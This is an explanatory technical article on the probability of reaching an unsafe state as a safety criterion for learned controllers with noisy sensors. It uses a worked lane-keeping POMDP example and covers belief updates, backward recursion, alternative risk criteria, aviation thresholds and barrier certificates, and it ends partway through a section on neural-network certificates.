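# The probability of reaching an unsafe state as a safety criterion for learned controllers under noisy observation

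## A controller that sees the state through noise

A controller is a rule that picks a machine's next action, such as how far to turn the wheel or how hard to brake. One way to judge its safety is to list the situations that count as failure and calculate how likely the machine is to reach one within a given time. The controller passes if that probability is below an agreed bound. This criterion suits taxiing aircraft, cars, robots and spacecraft, and it does not require proof that failure is impossible.

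The probability of reaching an unsafe state is harder to calculate when the controller learned its behaviour from data, because nobody wrote down the rule it follows. It is harder still when the controller acts on sensor readings that can be wrong. A car or drone that steers using a camera and a neural network has both problems.

### States, actions and failure

The *state* is everything about the system and its surroundings that the model uses to predict what happens next. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) gives a typical example for a car following a curving highway lane: the car's position, heading and speed, the angle between car and lane, and the car's distance $d$ from the middle of the lane. The *actions* are throttle, brake and steering. The *unsafe set* contains the states that count as failure, here every state with $|d| \ge L/2$, where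 $L$ is the width of the lane. This set has to be chosen carefully. If $d$ is measured to the middle of the car, the outer wheels cross the line before the state counts as unsafe.

At each time step, the controller (or *policy*) picks an action and the state changes. In Miao and colleagues' model, the present state and the action determine the next state exactly. Many other models instead use *transition probabilities*, where $T(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability of moving to state $s'$ when the controller takes action $a$ in state $s$. These probabilities depend only on the present state and action, which is the Markov property. This is less restrictive than it seems, because the state can include anything from the past that still matters, such as worn brakes, although this increases the number of states.

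The *horizon* is the number of steps over which failures count. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) requires that no possible trajectory touch the unsafe states at any step, whatever the lighting or weather within the modeled range. It also requires every trajectory to reach a goal. A probabilistic criterion is less strict because it allows some trajectories that enter the unsafe set and limits their total probability. The *reach probability* is the probability that the system enters the unsafe set at least once within the horizon.

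### Where the learning sits

Many designs have two parts. The first, perception, estimates the state, or the relevant parts of it, from raw sensor signals, and the second turns the estimate into an action. Either part can be a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers that training fits to data. The car of Miao and colleagues uses one network, LaneNet, to find the lane in the camera image and another, YOLO, to detect the vehicle ahead. Ordinary control software uses their outputs to drive the car. Rain and fog can increase the networks' errors, and the evaluation includes 45 simulated driving scenarios in which the combined system violated its safety requirement.

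*MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a racing drone that uses learned networks for both perception and control. One network finds the racing gates in the image from a single camera, and software combines the result with motion sensor readings and a model of the drone to estimate the drone's position. A second, very small network turns that estimate into motor commands 500 times a second. The team trained it by reinforcement learning, or trial and error in a simulator with a numerical reward for good flying. The drone beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament in April 2025.

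Simulated lap times closely matched the real ones. Simulated crash rates were less accurate because the simulator did not accurately model the errors of the vision-based state estimate, and those errors sometimes caused real crashes. A simulator can therefore predict a controller's ordinary performance roughly correctly and still give the wrong probability of reaching an unsafe state, because it underestimates the errors in the state estimate.

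In the third arrangement, a single network handles both perception and decision. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) traces the car industry's shift towards such networks, which take in camera images and output steering and acceleration. Its main example is version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, from 2024, in which one network replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code. Such a network need not contain any number that represents the car's distance from the middle of the lane, but an analyst still needs the state to define which situations are safe. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) therefore keeps a state space in the definition of this kind of controller's safety, even though it assumes that nobody can write down how the car moves or how its images arise.

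### The observation model

All three arrangements share the same loop, in which the state produces a reading, the reading leads to an action, and the action changes the state. The *observation model* describes the first step by giving the probability $O(o \mid s)$ that the controller receives reading $o$ when the state is $s$. Perfect perception is the special case in which the reading is the state itself.

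The modeller chooses what counts as a reading. It can be the raw image, which makes $O$ a distribution over thousands of pixels. It can also be the output of the perception network, as in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026), and then a small set of error rates describes the combined effect of the camera, scenery and network.

States, actions, transition probabilities and an observation model together make a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) credits the model to Åström in 1965 and its first algorithms to Smallwood and Sondik in 1973. The model became common in artificial intelligence after *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998), which opens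 with the example of a robot in an office building that sometimes overshoots when it turns and sometimes mistakes a corridor for a corner.

Using $O(o \mid s)$ means assuming that the probability of a reading depends only on the current state, so errors at different steps are independent once the states are given. If fog causes the errors and lasts for several steps, the modeller has to include it in the state. Otherwise, the model represents a long run of misreadings as a series of independent errors.

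### A vehicle in a lane

The running example is a three-state POMDP. A vehicle is at the centre of the road, at the edge, or off the road. The unsafe set contains only the off-road state, and a vehicle that leaves the road does not come back. The sensor reports either "centre" or "edge". The controller has two actions. It steers back when the sensor reports "edge" and holds course when it reports "centre".

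| Position | Sensor reports | Action | Position one step later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | "centre", always | hold course | centre 0.9, edge 0.1 |
| Edge | "edge", probability 0.9 | steer back | centre, always |
| Edge | "centre", probability 0.1 | hold course | off the road 0.5, edge 0.5 |
| Off the road | (no longer matters) | (no longer matters) | off the road, always |

Multiplying along the rows for the edge gives the probabilities for one step from there, which are 0.9 for returning to the centre, 0.05 for staying at the edge and 0.05 for leaving the road. All of the danger comes from the sensor's one misreading in ten rather than from the controller's rule, because with a perfect sensor the controller would bring the vehicle back from the edge every time and it would never leave the road.

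### The belief

A controller that cannot see the state can still track how likely each state is. The *belief* is the probability distribution over the current state, given all observations and actions so far. In the lane example, the belief is three numbers that add up to one.

Kaelbling and colleagues stress that the belief is a sufficient statistic for the past, so a controller that has computed it correctly can discard old readings and actions without losing any information about its current state. They also stress that the most probable state alone cannot, in general, replace the belief. A robot that is nearly sure of its position and a robot that is lost may have the same best guess, but only the lost one should stop to look for a landmark.

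The belief changes by Bayes' rule. If the old belief is $b$, the controller takes action $a$ and the next reading is $o$, the new belief in each state $s'$ is

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o \mid s') \sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}{\sum_{s''} O(o \mid s'') \sum_{s} T(s'' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}.$$

The inner sum applies the dynamics to the old belief to predict the probability of each next state before the new reading arrives. The factor $O(o \mid s')$ then multiplies each predicted probability by the chance of the actual reading in that state, so states where the reading is likely gain probability relative to states where it is unlikely. Dividing by the denominator, which is the sum of these products over all states, makes the new probabilities add up to one.

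Suppose the vehicle is certainly at the centre. It holds course for one step, and the sensor then reports "centre".

- Predict: centre 0.9, edge 0.1, off the road 0.
- Multiply by the probability of the reading "centre": $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$ for the centre and $0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$ for the edge.
- Normalise: the total is 0.91, so the belief in "edge" is $0.01/0.91$, or about 0.011.

The reading has cut the belief in "edge" from 0.1 to roughly one in ninety. If the sensor had reported "edge", the belief would have risen to 1, since the sensor never gives that reading at the centre.

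Out of 1,000 such steps, the vehicle stays at the centre in 900 and drifts to the edge in 100. The sensor detects 90 of the drifts and misses 10, so it reports "centre" 910 times, and 10 of those reports are false.

The 0.011 is the probability that the vehicle is at the edge, given a reading of "centre". It is different from the sensor's error rate at the edge, 0.1, which is the probability of reading "centre" when the vehicle is at the edge. The belief also depends on how likely the edge was before the reading. If the predicted probability of the edge had been 0.5, the same reading would have left a belief in "edge" of $0.05/0.55$, about 0.09.

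The controller in the lane example computes none of this. It has no memory and reacts only to the latest reading. The image-to-action network in Mao and colleagues' definition also takes only the current image. The belief is still well defined for these controllers, because it describes what someone with the model and the full record of readings and actions could conclude about the state.

### Process noise, measurement noise and aliasing

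Uncertainty enters a POMDP in several ways. *Process noise* is chance in how the state changes, such as the drift from centre to edge or the even odds of leaving the road when the vehicle holds course at the edge. It would exist even with a perfect sensor. *Measurement noise* is chance in the readings, so the same state can give different readings. When the vehicle is at the edge, for example, the sensor reads "edge" nine times in ten and "centre" otherwise. *Aliasing* means that different states give the same reading. For example, a single photograph taken from a moving car shows where the car is but hardly anything about how fast it is going.

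Authors disagree about which of these to call "partial observability". Spaan and Vlassis (2011), in *Perseus*, include both noisy readings and look-alike states. Mao, Sobolewski and Ruchkin (2023), in *How Safe Am I Given What I See?*, use the term only for the fact that a sequence of images need not determine the state, and treat process and measurement noise as a separate matter. *Robust Active Perception via Data-association aware Belief Space planning* (2016) distinguishes two kinds of aliasing. Two scenes are exactly aliased if they can produce the same noise-free observation. They are aliased in a looser, probabilistic sense if the probabilities of a reading differ by less than a small threshold. The lane example has no aliasing by either definition, since "centre" has probability 1 at the centre and only 0.1 at the edge. The noise still makes a report of "centre" mildly ambiguous.

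The Bayes update handles measurement noise and aliasing in the same way, through $O(o \mid s)$, but adding sensors of the same kind can help only with noise. If the vehicle has a second sensor with the same error rate and independent errors, and both sensors report "centre" after the first step, the belief in "edge" drops to $0.001/0.901$, about 0.001. If snow hides the road markings and every sensor reports "centre" at the edge as well, the reading has the same probability in both places, so the belief in "edge" stays at 0.1 however many of these sensors the vehicle carries.

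Movement can help a robot locate itself where more sensors of the same kind cannot. Kaelbling and colleagues show this with four squares in a row. The robot always recognises the third from the left, which is the goal, but the other three look identical. It moves in the intended direction with probability 0.9 and in the opposite direction otherwise, and a wall at either end stops it. At first it is equally likely to be in any of the three plain squares. After it tries to go east and does not see the goal, its belief is 0.1 for the first square and 0.45 each for the second and fourth. After a second attempt with the same result, the probability of the fourth square rises to 0.736, although the sensor reading was "plain square" both times. The robot never becomes certain, because any of its moves may have gone the wrong way.

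## What a bound on the reach probability says

A safety bound covers a whole run, from the starting state to the horizon, whereas a belief describes the state at one moment. The bound also depends on where the vehicle really is. If the lane vehicle leaves the road because its sensor reported "centre" when the vehicle was at the edge, the run counts as a failure, even though the controller followed its rule.

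### The definition

Abate, Prandini and colleagues (2008), in *Probabilistic Reachability and Safety for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, define the criterion for controlled systems with random disturbances. They test it on a building where only one room's heater can run at a time, calculating the probability that the rooms stay within a temperature range until the end of the time horizon.

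Let $A$ be the set of safe states, meaning everything outside the unsafe set, and let $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N$ be the states that the system passes through up to the horizon $N$. The indicator $\mathbf{1}_A(s)$ equals 1 if $s$ is safe and 0 if it is not. Multiplying the indicators along a run gives 1 if the system was safe at every step, and a single unsafe step makes the whole product 0. The expected value of the product is therefore the probability of staying safe throughout, and the reach probability is what remains:

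$$P_{\text{reach}} = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\prod_{k=0}^{N} \mathbf{1}_A(s_k)\right].$$

The expectation averages over all the randomness in the model, with the controller and starting state fixed. Abate and colleagues call the system safe with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ if $P_{\text{reach}} \le \varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, on average at most 10 runs in 1,000 reach an unsafe state.

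The product ignores how long a failure lasts. A vehicle that clips the grass for one step and a vehicle that stays in a ditch each count as one failed run. If the system can leave the unsafe set, the model must also record that it was there. Lesser and Oishi (2014), in *Reachability for Partially Observable Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, do this by adding a yes/no variable to the state that records whether the system has been safe so far. The lane vehicle needs no such variable because it never returns to the road once it leaves.

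Abate and colleagues give the definition for controllers that observe the true state. Lesser and Oishi extend it to controllers that choose each action using only past readings and actions. The formula is nearly the same, with indicators that still apply to the true states and an expectation that now also averages over the noise in the readings.

A vehicle that never moves may have a reach probability of zero and be useless. Summers and Lygeros (2010), in *Verification of discrete time stochastic hybrid systems*, therefore treat the *reach-avoid* problem, in which the system has to arrive at a target set $G$ within the horizon and stay out of the unsafe set until it does. If $G$ lies inside the safe set, the probability of success is

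$$P_{\text{reach-avoid}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=0}^{N} \mathbf{1}_G(s_j) \prod_{i=0}^{j-1} \mathbf{1}_{A \setminus G}(s_i)\right].$$

The term for step $j$ equals 1 only if the system first arrives at step $j$ and was safe at every earlier step, so at most one term in the sum is 1. One minus the probability of arriving safely is generally larger than the probability of entering the unsafe set before arrival, because it includes runs that stay safe but never arrive. Spacecraft rendezvous is a natural use of this probability. Lesser's *Stochastic Reachability for Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* describes a version in which the approaching craft must stay inside a cone in front of its target and reach the target without overshooting or colliding.

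### Working backwards from the horizon

Abate and colleagues prove that a backward recursion calculates the reach probability without listing every possible run. The recursion starts at the horizon, where the answer is obvious, and works back one step at a time.

The first job is to combine the sensor, the controller and the dynamics into one set of probabilities. For a controller that reacts only to the latest reading, the chance of moving from $s$ to $s'$ is

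$$P(s' \mid s) = \sum_o O(o \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, \pi(o)),$$

where $\pi(o)$ is the action that the controller takes after reading $o$. For the lane vehicle at the edge, this sum gives the familiar 0.9 for the centre, 0.05 for the edge and 0.05 for leaving the road.

Now let $W_n(s)$ be the probability of entering the unsafe set within the next $n$ steps, starting from $s$. With no steps left, $W_0$ is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 in a safe one. For every longer horizon, $W_n$ stays at 1 in unsafe states, and in safe states it is the average of the previous answers, weighted by where the next step leads:

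$$W_n(s) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s)\, W_{n-1}(s').$$

With one step left, a vehicle at the edge leaves the road with probability 0.05, and a vehicle at the centre cannot leave it because it has to drift to the edge first. With two steps left, the probability of leaving from the centre is therefore $0.9 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.005$. The next rows are computed the same way.

| Steps left | From the centre | From the edge |
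|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.0525 |
| 3 | 0.00975 | 0.0571 |
| 4 | 0.0145 | 0.0616 |
| 100 | about 0.38 | about 0.41 |

After the first few steps, if the vehicle is still on the road, it leaves with a probability of about 0.0048 at each step. The probability that it has stayed on the road shrinks by the same factor at each step, so the reach probability passes 0.99 before step 1,000 and tends to 1. For this vehicle, any bound below 1 holds only up to some horizon.

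If the analysis assumes a perfect sensor, the recursion returns 0 from both safe states at every horizon, because with such a sensor this vehicle never leaves the road. The real vehicle, whose sensor is wrong one time in ten, leaves the road within 100 steps in 38% of runs. Lesser and Oishi warn more generally that an analyst who wrongly assumes that the controller knows the state may overestimate the probability of staying safe. The output would not reveal the mistake, because the recursion is correct for the model it was given.

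### Neighbouring criteria

Several other criteria sound similar to the reach probability but can lead to the opposite conclusion. The table applies a limit of 0.01 to the lane vehicle, which starts at the centre, over a short horizon and a long one.

| Criterion | 3 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Reach probability | 0.00975, passes | 0.38, fails |
| Worst case: can the vehicle leave the road at all? | yes, fails | yes, fails |
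| Largest probability of leaving the road in any one step | 0.005, passes | 0.005, passes |
| Execution risk after the first step, if the sensor reports "centre" | 0.0107, fails | 0.38, fails |
| Expected cost, at one unit per step off the road | 0.01475, fails | about 20, fails |
| Long-run failures per step | 0.0048, passes | 0.0048, passes |

Every alternative disagrees with the reach probability in one of the two columns.

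The lane vehicle fails worst-case analysis, the stricter standard that Akinwande and colleagues apply, because one possible path leads off the road. A sensor that misses the edge only once in a million times would cut the two-step reach probability from 0.005 to 0.00000005, but the vehicle would still fail. In the heating problem of Abate and colleagues, the random disturbance has a normal distribution, which has no upper or lower limit, so every heating strategy would fail a worst-case test. Lesser calls the results of worst-case methods overly conservative for systems with random behaviour. These methods do have the advantage of needing no probabilities, so an analyst who knows which disturbances are possible, but not how often each occurs, can still use them.

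A limit on the risk in each step does not by itself keep the total risk low. The lane vehicle never has more than a 0.005 chance of leaving the road in any one step, so it would meet a limit of 0.01 per step indefinitely while its total risk grows towards certainty. An engineer who wants to bound the total risk by limiting each step has to divide the bound by the number of steps. Keeping the risk below 0.0001 in each of 100 steps guarantees a reach probability of at most 0.01, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities.

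Zhitnikov and Indelman (2023), in *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning*, propose a more careful limit on the belief at each step. With probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, every belief in the sequence must give the safe states a probability of at least $\delta$. They propose this because an ordinary limit on the probability of failure averages over the readings the robot might receive.

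Suppose that two robots each have a probability of 0.01 of colliding in the next step. The first robot's belief that it will collide is 0.01 after every possible reading. The second robot's belief is 0.5 after one reading in fifty, and all the other readings rule out a collision. Both robots have the same reach probability, but with $\delta = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, only the first passes. The second has a 0.02 chance, which is above $\varepsilon$, of a reading that lowers its belief in safety to 0.5, which is below $\delta$.

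*Execution risk* comes from planning, where the aim is to find a good controller rather than to check an existing one. A *chance-constrained* planner looks for the controller with the highest expected reward among those whose probability of failure stays within a bound. *Vulcan* (Ayton and Williams, 2018) defines execution risk as the probability of entering a failure state later in the run, given what has happened so far. At the start of a run from a safe state, this is the reach probability. *RAO* (Rodrigues Quemel e Assis Santana, Thiébaux and Williams, 2016) uses execution risk to plan with hidden states, and its planner discards branches that are too risky. According to Zhitnikov and Indelman, that planner enforces the bound from each belief at which the robot still has to act, not only from the first.

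This matters even in the lane example. With three steps to go, the reach probability is 0.00975, just under the limit. After the first step, the sensor reports "edge" with probability 0.09. The controller then steers back to the centre, and the one remaining step is too few for the vehicle to leave the road. All of the risk is therefore in the runs where the sensor reports "centre", which have probability 0.91, so the execution risk after that report is $0.00975/0.91$, or about 0.0107. The controller was within the limit at the start but exceeds it one step later, even though the sensor has reported the safer position.

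*Expected cost* equals the reach probability, as Ayton and Williams point out, if failure ends the run, entering a failure state has a cost of 1, and all other costs are 0. If the vehicle instead incurs a cost of 1 for every step it spends off the road, its expected cost over three steps is $0 + 0.005 + 0.00975 = 0.01475$, because a vehicle that left at the second step is counted twice. Costs can account for the duration and severity of a failure, but averaging them lets good outcomes offset bad ones.

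*Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) shows how odd the result can be with the example of a rover that has to choose between two tunnels. Tunnel B is certainly smooth, and tunnel A is rocky with probability 0.5. Rocks cost 10 in wheel damage, and the limit on expected cost is 5. The rover can look at tunnel A through a sensor that is right 80% of the time. If the sensor reports rocks, the expected cost of tunnel A rises to 8. In a simplified version of the problem, the optimal plan still sends the rover into tunnel A, which brings more reward. The plan meets the limit because the sensor reports no rocks in the other half of the runs, where the expected cost is 2, so the average is exactly 5.

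Ho and colleagues call this behaviour stochastic self-destruction. The plan is the best one that satisfies the constraint as written, so the behaviour does not come from a poor algorithm. They propose reapplying the limit after every possible history, to the cost so far plus the expected cost still to come. They prefer this to a worst-case constraint, which may be too cautious for a robot that is always somewhat unsure of its state.

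The same weakness affects any bound that applies only from the start of a run, including a bound on the reach probability. A bound of 0.01 permits a controller that continues toward near-certain failure in one run out of 100, as long as the other 99 are safe.

Instead of imposing a constraint, designers sometimes subtract a penalty for failure from the reward. *Approximability of Constant-horizon Constrained POMDP* repeats the known objection that the resulting controller is very sensitive to the size of the penalty and can turn out far too risky or far too conservative.

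*Average failure rates*, which are common in engineering, leave out the horizon. If the lane vehicle restarted at the centre after each failure, it would leave the road once every 210 steps on average, a rate of about 0.0048 per step. The rate is the same for a trip of three steps and a trip of 100, although the risk to the passenger is very different.

The conversion from a rate to a risk per trip also depends on how the risk arises. Aviation usually uses the average probability of failure per flight hour, which MathPages' *Probability for Regulatory Requirements* defines as the average probability of the failure over an aircraft's flights, divided by the average flight length. The article compares two systems that each have a failure rate of one in a billion per hour on ten-hour flights. The first system's risk grows with time in the air, while the second's is the same for every flight.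 On two-hour flights, the first system's rate is still one in a billion per hour, but the second's rises to five in a billion because the same risk is spread over a fifth of the time. If both systems meet a limit on the risk per flight on ten-hour flights, they also meet it on two-hour flights, but the second system would exceed a limit of one in a billion per hour on the shorter flights.

### What a complete claim has to fix

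No one can check the claim "the reach probability is below 0.01" without more detail. For the lane vehicle over three steps, the figure of 0.00975 depends on all of the following.

- The starting state. From the edge, the number is 0.0571. Abate and colleagues turn this around and calculate the set of starting states from which the system meets a given bound. For a bound of 0.01 that set contains only the centre, and for a bound of 0.06 it contains the edge as well.
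- The horizon, including the length of a step. A bound of 0.01 is true for three steps and false for four. Some tasks have a natural horizon. Lesser's example is an automated anaesthetic pump, where the drug has to stay within safe concentrations for the duration of the surgery.
- The controller. If the vehicle ignored its sensor and always held course, the number would be 0.12.
- The disturbances. The model assumes that the vehicle drifts from the centre with probability 0.1 per step. If strong wind can raise this to 0.15, the number can be as high as 0.01425. Ding, Kamgarpour and colleagues, in *A Stochastic Games Framework for Verification and Control*, handle such cases as a game between the controller and an opponent, so that the resulting probability holds against the least favourable disturbance.
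- The observation model. If the sensor misses the edge twice in ten times instead of once, the number doubles to 0.02.

The figure of 0.00975 is exact, given the model. For larger systems an exact calculation is usually infeasible, so the analyst has to use an estimate or a bound. In *Approximate Safety Verification and Control of Partially Observable Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2014), Lesser and Oishi calculate a value that approaches from below the highest achievable probability of staying safe. Any error is on the cautious side, because one minus this value can only overstate the risk.

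Certificates are mathematical functions that prove an upper bound on the reach probability, so they err toward overestimating it. Sampling gives an estimate, which needs a confidence level before it becomes a bound. For example, 300 independent simulated runs without a failure give a point estimate of 0, but they only support a bound of 0.01 on the reach probability at 95% confidence. The 0.01 limits how often the vehicle fails, and the 95% describes how often the statistical procedure produces a true bound. If the sensor's error rates are also estimated from data, they add more uncertainty.

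A full claim for the lane vehicle might be that, starting at the centre with this controller, a drift probability of 0.1 and a sensor that misses the edge one time in ten, the vehicle leaves the road within three steps with probability at most 0.01. Each part of this claim can be wrong separately.

### Choosing the threshold

No calculation can determine how much risk is acceptable. People often start from the current accident rate and ask for a lower one.

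The best-known official number comes from civil aviation. US rules require any catastrophic failure condition in an airliner's systems to be "extremely improbable". *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on how manufacturers can show this, interprets the phrase as an average probability on the order of $10^{-9}$ (one in a billion) or less per flight hour. It defines "catastrophic" as causing multiple fatalities, usually with the loss of the airplane. The usual tolerance for "on the order of" can include a factor of three, so the second MathPages system, at five in a billion on short flights, would be outside it.

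The number comes from rough estimates. According to *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*, an article in the aviation magazine Vertical, there were about four accidents per million flight hours worldwide in the 1970s, and aircraft systems accounted for perhaps a tenth of them, or four per ten million hours. Regulators wanted an improvement and set a goal of less than one per ten million hours, or $10^{-7}$ per hour, for all systems together. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, a large aircraft is assumed to have about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, so each is allotted a hundredth of the total, or $10^{-9}$ per hour.

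The division matters when someone applies the aircraft limit to another machine. The limit of one in a billion per hour is for a single failure condition, and the whole aircraft is allowed about 100 times as much. If a designer applied the same limit to each of 10,000 possible failures of a driverless car, the total allowed could be as high as $10^{-5}$ per hour.

The FAA also does not rely on the number alone. Meeting it is some evidence of compliance, but not necessarily enough, and the manufacturer has to justify its assumptions and data. The FAA separately requires that no single failure result in a catastrophic condition. Aviation thus keeps part of the worst-case approach alongside the probabilistic one, which seems sensible when the calculated probabilities are too small to check directly against experience.

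A fixed limit on the probability of failure suits passenger vehicles better than exploration. Ayton and Williams consider an underwater vehicle that collects samples in Europa's ocean. With a strict limit, the vehicle stays away from obstacles even if the most interesting samples are next to them. With a loose limit, it takes large risks for samples that are only slightly better. Their planner lets the limit rise with the expected reward, but more slowly as the reward grows, so a mission that is already successful is allowed little additional risk for more reward. This is reasonable when the people who gain from the mission are also the ones who would lose the vehicle. It is much harder to defend on a public road, where the reward goes to the passenger or the operator and part of the risk falls on pedestrians.

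### How bad the failure is, and for whom

The main objection to the reach probability is that it treats all failures alike. A car that leaves the road enters the unsafe set whether it ends up on an empty verge or in a bus queue. A designer can lower the reach probability by preventing many harmless failures while a rare and terrible one becomes more likely. The reach probability also doesn't show who gets hurt.

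The usual way to account for severity is to define several unsafe sets, each with its own bound. The FAA's guidance limits catastrophic conditions to about $10^{-9}$ per flight hour. The limit is about $10^{-7}$ for hazardous conditions, which include serious or fatal injuries to a small number of people other than the flight crew, and about $10^{-5}$ for major ones, which might cause physical distress and possibly injuries. Under the guidance, manufacturers should also consider people outside the aircraft where relevant, such as ground crew near a door or a thrust reverser that moves unexpectedly. The planning model that Ho and colleagues start from similarly allows several kinds of cost at once, each with its own limit.

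In the lane example, suppose one in ten departures from the road ends on a pavement where people walk. Over three steps, the vehicle then leaves the road with probability 0.00975 and reaches the pavement with probability 0.000975. It would meet a bound of 0.01 on leaving the road, but would exceed a separate bound of 0.0001 on reaching the pavement by a factor of almost ten. The calculation is no harder, but the model's state must now include what is beside the road as well as the vehicle's position in the lane.

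Separate bounds answer most of the objection, but each class still contains failures of different sizes. In the FAA's guidance, "multiple fatalities" means two or more, so the loss of two people and the loss of 200 fall into the same class. The bounds are also averages over runs, which can hide an unequal distribution of risk. If a delivery robot uses ten streets equally often and nine of them carry no risk, an overall collision probability of 0.001 per trip means a probability of 0.01 per trip on the tenth street. For the bound to protect the people who live there, the analyst would have to define a separate unsafe set for them before the analysis begins.

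## Computing the reach probability of one given controller

Calculating the reach probability of a given controller is easier than designing a controller that acts on noisy readings. A designer has to choose each action to suit every state that the readings leave possible. The calculation averages over all the places the vehicle could be and over the controller's possible reactions to each reading, so the analyst does not have to work out where the vehicle is.

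### One chain for the system, the sensor and the controller

The combined probabilities $P(s' \mid s)$ in the lane vehicle's backward recursion form a *Markov chain*, a model in which the probability of each next state is fixed and depends only on the present state.

This works because the lane controller has no memory. If a controller stores information, such as how often it has recently detected the edge, the vehicle's position alone no longer determines the probabilities of what happens next. Making the memory part of the state solves this problem. *Permissive Finite-State Controllers of POMDPs using Parameter Synthesis* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2017) does this for controllers with a finite number of memory settings. Each state of the resulting chain pairs a system state with a memory setting. In the paper's worked example, the controller picks a certain action with probability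 0.5, the action moves the system to a certain state with probability 0.6, and the controller keeps its memory setting with probability 0.5. The chain therefore moves to the pair of that new state and the unchanged memory setting with probability $0.5 \times 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.15$.

A controller with $k$ memory settings multiplies the number of states by at most $k$. If the lane controller stored its last reading, for instance, the chain would have at most six states instead of three, and the recursion would run on them unchanged. Without a horizon, the calculation becomes a set of linear equations, as Ahmadi, Jansen and colleagues (2019) note in *Control Theory Meets POMDPs*. If $h$ is the probability of ever leaving the road, the equations for the lane vehicle are

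$$h_{\text{centre}} = 0.9\,h_{\text{centre}} + 0.1\,h_{\text{edge}}, \qquad h_{\text{edge}} = 0.9\,h_{\text{centre}} + 0.05\,h_{\text{edge}} + 0.05.$$

The first equation makes the two probabilities equal, and the second then makes both of them 1.

This method requires the controller's memory to be finite. A controller that tracks its exact belief can have infinitely many memory settings, because a belief is a list of real numbers. Over a finite horizon, the analyst could still enumerate every sequence of readings, but a sensor with two possible readings can produce about $10^{30}$ sequences in 100 steps.

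A chain can also be too large when the controller has no memory. The position, heading and speed of a car are four numbers, and a grid with 100 values for each has 100 million states. With ten numbers, the grid would have $10^{20}$ states. If the controller uses a camera, computing even one transition probability requires a sum over all possible images. In an analysis of a taxiing aircraft, a small table of error rates therefore replaced the camera and network. For large chains, the analyst has to use a bound or an estimate instead of the exact probability.

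### Certificates

A certificate is a function $V$ that gives each state a danger score. The scores have to satisfy three conditions:

- $V$ is never negative.
- $V$ is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- From any safe state $s$, the expected score one step later is at most $V(s) + c$, for some fixed $c \ge 0$.

The reach probability over $N$ steps is then at most $V(s_0) + cN$, where $s_0$ is the starting state.

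To prove the bound, we freeze each run when it enters the unsafe set. The expected score starts at $V(s_0)$ and rises by at most $c$ per step, so after $N$ steps it is at most $V(s_0) + cN$. Every failed run has a score of at least 1 and no run has a score below 0, so the expected score is at least the probability of failure.

For the lane vehicle, let $V$ be 0 at the centre, $1/21$ at the edge and 1 off the road, with $c = 1/210$. From the centre, the expected score after one step is $0.1 \times 1/21 = 1/210$, a rise of exactly $c$. From the edge, it is $0.05 \times 1/21 + 0.05 = 11/210$, which is also a rise of $c$ from the edge's score of $10/210$. The reach probability from the centre is therefore at most $N/210$.

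Each score is the fraction of the vehicle's average time on the road, starting from the centre, that has been used up. The vehicle takes 210 steps on average to leave the road from the centre and 200 from the edge, so a vehicle at the edge has used up 10 of its 210 steps, or $1/21$.

If $c = 0$, the expected score never rises, so the sequence of scores is a *supermartingale* and the bound is $V(s_0)$ for every horizon. The lane vehicle eventually leaves the road with probability 1, so no useful certificate of this type exists for it. *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems* (2025) traces the version with an allowance $c$ to Kushner in 1967 and to Steinhardt and Tedrake in 2012. Engineers often call both versions *barrier certificates*.

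A fixed allowance becomes wasteful over long horizons. Santoyo, Dutreix and Coogan (2019), in *A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control*, let the permitted rise depend on the current score. In one case of their theorem, the expected next score may be at most $(1-\beta)V(s) + \beta$. The safety margin $1 - V$ then shrinks on average by a factor of no less than $1-\beta$ per step, which gives the bound

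$$1 - (1 - V(s_0))(1-\beta)^N.$$

For the lane vehicle, a score of about 0.0478 at the edge and $\beta \approx 0.00478$ satisfy this condition.

| Steps | True reach probability | Bound with fixed $c$ | Bound with shrinking margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.00975 | 0.0143 | 0.0143 |
| 4 | 0.0145 | 0.0190 | 0.0190 |
| 100 | 0.378 | 0.476 | 0.381 |
| 300 | 0.762 | above 1, useless | 0.763 |

Over three steps, the vehicle's probability of reaching an unsafe state is within the limit of 0.01, but neither certificate can prove it. No other choice of the three scores improves the fixed-$c$ bound for horizons shorter than 210 steps. Failing to certify a controller therefore does not show that it is dangerous.

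### Neural networks as certificates

The scores can be found by hand for three states, but with continuous states the conditions have to hold at infinitely many points. Santoyo and colleagues search for the scores among polynomials, using an optimisation method that writes each condition as a sum of squares to guarantee that it holds everywhere. The method requires polynomial dynamics and a polynomial controller, so it cannot handle most neural networks.

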